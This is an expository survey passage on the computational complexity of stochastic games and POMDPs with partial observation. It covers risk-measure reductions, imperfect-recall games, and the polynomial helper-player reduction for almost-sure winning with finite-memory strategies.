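*Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs*, by Latha, Žikelić and colleagues (2026), extends the equivalence to players who collect rewards, with the same opponent. The translations in both directions need only logarithmic working memory, so they take polynomial time. They preserve the entire probability distribution of the reward, up to a constant factor. For example, translating a robust POMDP into a game splits every step in two, which halves the long-run average reward. For discounted rewards, a discount factor of 0.81 becomes 0.9, and the total is multiplied by 0.9.

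Preserving the distribution matters if the player cares about risk as well as the average reward. A common risk measure, conditional value-at-risk, is the average reward over the worst outcomes, say the worst 10%. Suppose she receives a reward of 1 if she reaches a target and 0 otherwise. If she reaches it with probability 0.95, half of the worst 10% of outcomes give a reward of 0 and half give 1, so the measure is 0.5. If she reaches it with probability 0.9 or less, the measure is 0. She can therefore make the measure positive exactly when she can reach the target with probability above 0.9, and deciding whether she can is undecidable for POMDPs.

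Latha and colleagues use this idea to transfer lower bounds from POMDPs to robust POMDPs and games. They consider the expected reward, conditional value-at-risk, a measure that subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average, and entropic risk, which weights outcomes exponentially. The results depend mainly on how the rewards add up:

| Reward | Is the value at least, or above, a given number? |
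| --- | --- |
| Total over a fixed number of steps | decidable, PSPACE-hard |
| Total over an infinite play | undecidable |
| Long-run average | undecidable |
| Discounted total | "above" is undecidable for expected reward and conditional value-at-risk, open for the other two measures |

Discounted values can still be approximated to any accuracy, because distant rewards contribute very little. With full observation, the threshold problems for total and average rewards are at least as hard as simple stochastic games under all four measures, but simple stochastic games are now known to be in P.

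### A player who forgets

A lone player can replace chance if she forgets her own choices. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies such players as models of teams with limited communication or programs that must not store private data. The games are finite trees. A strategy assigns one probability distribution to each group of positions that the player can't tell apart, even if a play passes through that group several times.

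In one example, a driver passes up to three identical exits. Taking the third pays 6, and every other outcome pays 0. She can't remember how many exits she has passed, so she must continue with the same probability c at each. Her expected payoff is 6c²(1 − c). She gets 0 if she always continues or always leaves, but 8/9 on average if c = 2/3. Randomising therefore helps her even though the game has no opponent and no chance moves.

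The averaging argument fails here because σₓ uses a different random number at each step. For some sequences, σₓ passes two exits and takes the third, which the driver can't do without knowing which exit she is at. Because she is forgetful, any pure strategy she uses must treat all three exits alike. Choosing a pure strategy at random before she sets off doesn't help either, because each one earns 0.

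The same effect can replace a chance move. Suppose a fair coin decides between one subgame worth 4 and another worth 2, for an average of 3. Instead of tossing the coin, the player chooses left or right twice and cannot tell the second choice from the first. Left followed by right leads to the first subgame, and right followed by left leads to the second. Choosing the same direction twice ends the game with a payoff of 0.

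If she chooses left with probability p, she reaches each subgame with probability p(1 − p). The two are therefore equally likely whatever p is, like heads–tails and tails–heads with a biased coin. Her expected payoff, p(1 − p)(4 + 2), is at most 1.5, reached at p = 1/2. This is half of the original 3. If she remembered her first choice, she would play left and then right and get 4.

Longer sequences can replace draws that have more outcomes. For example, four forgotten choices can produce two lefts and two rights in six equally likely orders. In the hidden-move gadget, neither player knows the other's number, whereas here one player makes every choice without knowing her other choices.

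Tewolde and colleagues first combine all chance moves into a single draw at the start of the tree, then replace that draw with choices that a player makes and then forgets. The number of these choices is at most logarithmic in the size of the tree, and all their hardness results still hold without chance. For a single player, deciding whether she can earn at least a given amount is ∃ℝ-hard. Even an approximate version is NP-hard in games with no chance moves and a single group of positions, which any play visits at most twice. Without chance moves, a player with perfect memory would only have to find the leaf with the highest payoff.

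## Winning with probability one and finite memory: an exponential reduction replaced by a polynomial one

Unlike the driver at the three exits, a player with a finite-memory strategy can choose what she forgets, because she designs the machine that stores her memory. The machine has a finite set of memory values, a rule for updating the current value after each observation, and a rule for picking an action. She can alternate between two actions with two memory values, but she can't count rounds without limit, because that would take infinitely many.

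If player 1 has the partial view in a one-sided stochastic game, no algorithm can decide whether she can win a parity objective with probability 1. The question becomes decidable if she has to use finite memory. In 2013, Sumit Nain and Moshe Vardi solved it in doubly exponential time, using an exponential reduction to tree automata. A year later, a polynomial reduction replaced theirs and reduced the running time to a single exponential.

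### What finite memory changes

Suppose player 1 commits to a machine with M memory values. Player 2 sees everything, so he faces a Markov decision process with |S| × M states, each a pair of a game state and a memory value. With probability 1, play eventually stays within a set of pairs that it keeps visiting. A polynomial-time algorithm can check whether player 2 can steer play into a set whose smallest number is odd, and the answer depends only on which transitions are possible.

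Trying machines in order of size will therefore find a winning one if any exists. If none exists, the search never ends, so an algorithm also needs a bound on the memory that a winning strategy can require. No computable bound exists when memory is unlimited, since some strategies win only by using more and more memory.

The snowball game shows what player 1 can lose by this restriction. Suppose she now holds the snowball and wants to keep player 2 from getting home dry. He gets home dry if she throws while he hides, or if she waits while he runs. She can throw with probability 1/4 in the first round, 1/8 in the second, 1/16 in the third, and so on. If he hides forever, the probability that she never throws is about 0.58. If he runs in some round, she may hit him. So whatever he does, she succeeds with positive probability.

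No finite machine can do this, because its throwing probabilities eventually repeat in a cycle. If any probability in the cycle is positive, he hides forever and she almost surely throws while he is hidden. If all are 0, he runs during the cycle and she does not throw.

Carayol and colleagues build on this game to prove that, for pure strategies with unlimited memory, no algorithm can decide whether player 1 can stay safe with positive probability. With finite memory, deciding this takes exponential time.

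Questions about the value remain undecidable. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) note in *Revealing POMDPs* that these include whether player 1 can win with probability arbitrarily close to 1. For reachability, restricting strategies to finite memory doesn't lower the value. If a strategy reaches the target with probability 0.99, it reaches it within some fixed number of rounds with almost the same probability, and a finite machine can store a plan for those rounds.

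### Strategies as trees

We can draw a strategy for player 1 as an infinite tree. Each node stands for a sequence of observations, is labeled with the action she plays after that sequence, and has one branch for each possible next observation.

An alternating tree automaton reads such a tree from the root down. At each node, the automaton's state and the node's label determine a formula made of "and" and "or", which specifies which copies of the automaton continue, in which states and along which branches. The automaton accepts the tree if some set of choices among the "or" alternatives makes every copy's path meet the parity condition.

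The game with four hidden states from the subset construction gives a small example. Player 2 secretly picks the starting state, and player 1 wins by playing *a*, *b* and *c*. In the automaton, label *a* in state 3 gives the formula "2 and 4", because player 2 may choose either successor. On the winning tree, the copies move as follows:

| Label | States of the copies afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| start | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
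| *a* | 2, 4 |
| *b* | 3 |
| *c* | win |

All copies at a node read the same label, so player 1 has to play the same action in all the states she can't tell apart. If the first label were *c*, the copy in state 1 would move to "loss" and the automaton would reject the tree. If an ally of player 1 chose the successor of state 3, the formula would be "2 or 4", and one surviving copy would be enough.

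Player 1 can surely win the game exactly when the automaton accepts at least one tree. For n automaton states and k observations, the standard method for deciding this, the emptiness problem, is to build and solve a full-observation parity game with about (kn)^n states. If the automaton accepts any tree, it accepts one that a machine with about (kn)^n memory values can generate, which gives the missing bound on memory.

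### The exponential translation

Chance moves cannot be treated as either "and" or "or". Suppose that in each round player 2 puts a coin in one of two opaque boxes, and chance opens one of them, each with probability 1/2. If the opened box is empty, they play another round. Player 1 makes no decisions and gets the coin with probability 1.

If the automaton treated the draw as "and", it would reject, because the draw could pick the wrong box every time. If it treated the draw as "or", it would accept even in a version where an empty box means a permanent loss, so she gets the coin only half the time.

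Nain and Vardi dealt with chance by looking at where play ends up. Once both players fix finite-memory strategies, the game becomes a finite Markov chain, and play eventually enters a recurrent class, a set of states where it stays forever and keeps returning to every state. Player 1 wins with probability 1 if the smallest number in every recurrent class that play can reach is even.

According to Chatterjee and colleagues, the translation is exponential because it enumerates the possible recurrent classes and the sets of states in which one player could keep the play once the other's strategy is fixed. A game with 20 states has more than a million non-empty sets of states. The emptiness test takes time exponential in the size of the automaton, which is itself exponential, and this gives the 2EXPTIME bound.

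### A helper at every chance state

Chatterjee and colleagues (2014) avoid the enumeration by replacing each chance state with a small contest. The contest is the 2003 gadget for full observation, except that a new player 3 makes player 1's moves. Player 3 sees everything and wants player 1 to win.

In the box game, let *l* be the chance state in which the coin is in the left box. Chance moves from *l* either to *g*, where player 1 has the coin for good, or to *h*, where player 2 hides it again. State *g* has number 0 and all other states have number 1. The gadget for *l* looks like this:

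```
l: player 2 names 0 or 2
|
+-- 0: play passes through 0, player 2 picks g or h
|
+-- 2: player 3 answers 1 or 2
       |
       +-- 1: play passes through 1, player 3 picks g or h
       |
       +-- 2: play passes through 2, player 2 picks g or h
```

Player 2 loses if he names 0 forever, and as soon as he names 2, player 3 moves to *g*. Player 1's side therefore wins every play, which matches the original game, where she wins with probability 1.

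Player 1 gets the same observation throughout the gadget as in *l*. Every gadget takes three moves, so she learns nothing by counting steps.

Player 3 can still try to signal secret information to player 1, but player 1 can't rely on it. Suppose player 2 hides the coin in the left or right box. Everyone then sees a fair toss come up "left" or "right", and player 1 opens a box, losing permanently if it is empty. Player 3 could make the toss point to the coin, but player 2 can name 0 once and choose a misleading result himself. If a wrong box only meant another round, signals could help player 1, but a random toss would also point to the coin half the time.

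### Both directions of the equivalence

The proof fixes a finite-memory strategy for player 1 and compares the two games that remain. Player 2 plays against chance in the original game and against player 3 in the new game, which has full observation and no chance. Let W be the set of (state, memory value) pairs from which player 3 can win every play.

Suppose the original game starts in W. Play can't leave W, because player 2 could match any draw that led outside by naming 0 in the gadget and making the same move. With probability 1, play settles in a set of pairs that it keeps visiting. If the smallest number in that set were odd, player 2 could beat player 3 there, by the argument for the full-observation gadget. This is impossible inside W, so the smallest number is even and player 1 wins with probability 1.

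Now suppose the game starts outside W. Player 2 has a memoryless strategy that beats player 3, and he makes the same moves against chance. Player 1 could still win with probability 1 in two ways:

- Play could settle outside W in a set whose smallest number is even. Player 3 could then use that set to win the new game, again as in the full-observation proof.
- Play could reach W with probability 1. Then there would always be a path to W. Whenever player 2 named 2 or more, player 3 could answer with the odd number just below and take a step along such a path. Either play would reach W, where player 3 wins, or player 2 would name 0 infinitely often and lose.

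Both contradict the choice of player 2's strategy. So with positive probability, play settles outside W in a set whose smallest number is odd, and player 1 loses.

This argument works for each finite-memory strategy separately, so player 1 can use the same strategy in both games. Player 2 may use unlimited memory, because it gives him no advantage in a finite Markov decision process.

Swapping the players' roles, which was enough for positive winning with full observation, doesn't work here because the players see different things. Chatterjee and colleagues instead let player 3 choose the outcome of a draw, but doing so requires passing through −1, the smallest odd number in the game. If a draw leads to a permanent win with probability 1/100 and to a loss otherwise, player 3 can pass through −1 once and move to the win. If player 3 kept choosing outcomes this way forever, −1 would recur and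 player 1 would lose. Adding 2 to every number removes the negative one.

### Where the saved exponential comes from

A game with n states and d different numbers becomes a three-player game with O(nd) states. For example, 100 chance states with numbers up to 9 become at most 1,800 states.

The translation to an automaton is then direct. Game states become automaton states, and player 1's actions become labels. "And" joins the possible successors where player 2 moves, and "or" joins them where player 3 moves. If we write each number before the choice that follows it, the formula for the gadget at *l* is

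[0: *g* and *h*] and ([1: *g* or *h*] or [2: *g* and *h*]).

Both solutions end with an emptiness test for alternating parity tree automata, so they differ only in how they get there:

| | Nain and Vardi, 2013 | Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How the automaton handles chance | lists recurrent behaviours | gadgets with a helper |
| Size of the automaton | exponential | polynomial |
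| Emptiness test | exponential in the automaton's size | exponential in the automaton's size |
| Total time | doubly exponential | exponential |

The automaton's size greatly affects (kn)^n. When k = 2, this value is 10⁵ for an automaton with five states and 64³², or about 6 × 10⁵⁷, for one with 2⁵ = 32 states.

The problem is EXPTIME-complete, both for winning with probability 1 and for winning with positive probability. The lower bound already holds for reachability and safety objectives. If player 1 has a finite-memory winning strategy, exponential memory is always enough, and sometimes she needs that much.

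*The Complexity of Synthesis from Probabilistic Components* uses this result for its controllers that can't react to how long an observation lasts. Each repeated observation in its modified game has the number 0, so player 2 loses if he repeats one forever.

### Why player 1 cannot be her own helper

In the 2003 gadget, player 1 answers player 2 and sometimes picks the successor herself. In the box game, she would then have to choose a box without seeing the coin. Player 2 knows her strategy, so if it is pure, he always hides the coin in the box she won't open and names 2. She can answer 1, but she opens an empty box every time, 1 recurs, and she loses. Randomising wouldn't help, because she must win every play of the new game and could still guess wrong forever.

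Player 3 needs a complete view so that he can always open the right box. If he had a partial view that differed from player 1's, the reduction would lead to a much harder class of games. Even sure reachability is undecidable when two allies with incomparable partial views play against a fully informed opponent, an earlier result that Chatterjee and Doyen (2014) recall in *Games with a Weak Adversary*.

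A polynomial reduction to two-player games without chance exists, because sure winning in one-sided deterministic games is also EXPTIME-complete. But that reduction simulates a Turing machine, whereas the third player makes it possible to replace the chance states one at a time and leave the rest of the game unchanged.

### An opponent who also has a partial view

If player 2 can't see the exact state, he can't play his part in the gadget either. Chatterjee and Doyen therefore add a fully informed player 4, who opposes player 1 and plays the gadget against player 3 at each former chance state. The players commit to their strategies in numerical order, so once players 1 and 2 have fixed theirs, players 3 and 4 are left with a game with full observation.

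Suppose player 2 sees more than player 1 does, though not everything. Two steps then lead back to an ordinary two-player game:

1. Player 4 merges with player 2. The merged player has player 2's view. He picks player 2's action and a table that gives player 4's move for each state the play could be in.
2. Player 2's belief sets become the new states, and player 1 takes over player 3's choices. To keep those choices secret, she specifies only which observation player 2 receives after each of his possible actions.

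The belief sets make the game exponentially larger, and solving this larger game takes time exponential in its size, so the total time is doubly exponential. If player 2 sees everything, each belief set contains a single state and the total time is singly exponential.

No reduction can remove this exponential for pure strategies, because the problem is 2EXPTIME-hard even for reachability. Chatterjee and Doyen's proof resembles the one by Carayol and colleagues, except that player 2 counts the tape cells himself and chance checks one bit of his count.

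The table shows the cost of deciding whether player 1 can win with probability 1:

| Her strategies | What he sees | Reachability | Parity, finite memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| pure | everything | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| pure | more than she does | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| randomised | everything | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| randomised | more than she does | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-hard, in 2EXPTIME |

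For parity objectives, player 2 must also use finite memory in the rows where he has a partial view. Without this restriction, the problem is undecidable even if player 1 has no choices, because player 2 then faces a POMDP and it is undecidable whether he can visit a given set of states infinitely often with positive probability.

Chatterjee and Doyen also apply their results to software that several parties build in sequence. One team completes some modules, an outside supplier completes others, and the first team then finishes the rest. The finished system must work in any environment. These four steps correspond to the four players. The players' views are partial because the early modules can't read the later ones' private variables.

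### When player 1 knows more than player 2

Player 1 may need a non-elementary amount of memory if she sees everything and player 2 doesn't. For three-player games of this kind, Chatterjee and Doyen prove decidability only for reachability and safety.

For reachability, they turn the helper, player 3, back into chance. Once players 1 and 2 have fixed their strategies, player 3 needs only one finite path to the target. Such a path exists exactly when uniformly random choices in place of his would reach the target with positive probability. The three-player question is therefore the same as positive winning in a two-player stochastic game, which earlier work had shown to be decidable.

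For safety, they count how many histories that look the same to player 2 lead to each state. Every branch of the search eventually reaches a point where each count is at least as large as it was at some earlier point. Player 1 can then repeat what she did from that earlier point on, since extra hidden histories do her no harm. So the search tree is finite.

### Later results on the open cases

The 2014 papers left open whether parity is decidable when both players have partial views and finite memory, with no assumption about who knows more. The question is hard even for reachability. In that case, restricting the players to finite memory makes no difference, and Latha and colleagues still listed the complexity of winning with probability 1 as open in August 2026.

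There has been more progress on the case of a better-informed opponent. Carayol and colleagues extended the 2EXPTIME result for pure strategies to Büchi objectives without any restriction on memory. Their algorithm starts with all of player 1's belief sets and repeatedly discards those from which she can't reach the target with positive probability while staying among the sets that remain. From each remaining set, she can reach the target within a fixed number of rounds with at least a fixed positive probability. By starting again after each such period, she visits the target infinitely often with probability 1. A winning strategy therefore never needs more than doubly exponential memory.

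Asadi and colleagues restrict the game instead of the strategies. They study revealing POMDPs, in which the player has a positive probability of learning the current state each time play enters one. Earlier work had shown that deciding whether the player can win a parity objective with probability 1 is EXPTIME-complete for these POMDPs, even with unlimited memory.

In the POMDP where a hidden toss leads from *c* to L or R, finishing succeeds in L but fails in R. By waiting longer, the player can get a success probability arbitrarily close to 1, but she can never attain 1. If each arrival in a state has a 1% chance of being announced, however, she can start, wait for an announcement, and finish only if it is L. If it is R, she keeps waiting, and if it is *c*, she starts again. She never finishes in R, and L is eventually announced, so she succeeds with probability 1 and needs to remember only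 the last announcement.

Asadi and colleagues prove that in every revealing POMDP with a parity objective, some strategy attains the value. So a player who can win with probability arbitrarily close to 1 can also win with probability 1, and deciding whether she can is EXPTIME-complete.

The value is the highest probability of reaching a state from which she can win with probability 1, and knowing she is there. Asadi and colleagues approximate it to any accuracy in exponential time by looking a limited number of steps ahead and using a finite set of her possible beliefs. For general POMDPs, no algorithm can approximate the value, even if the player has to use finite memory.
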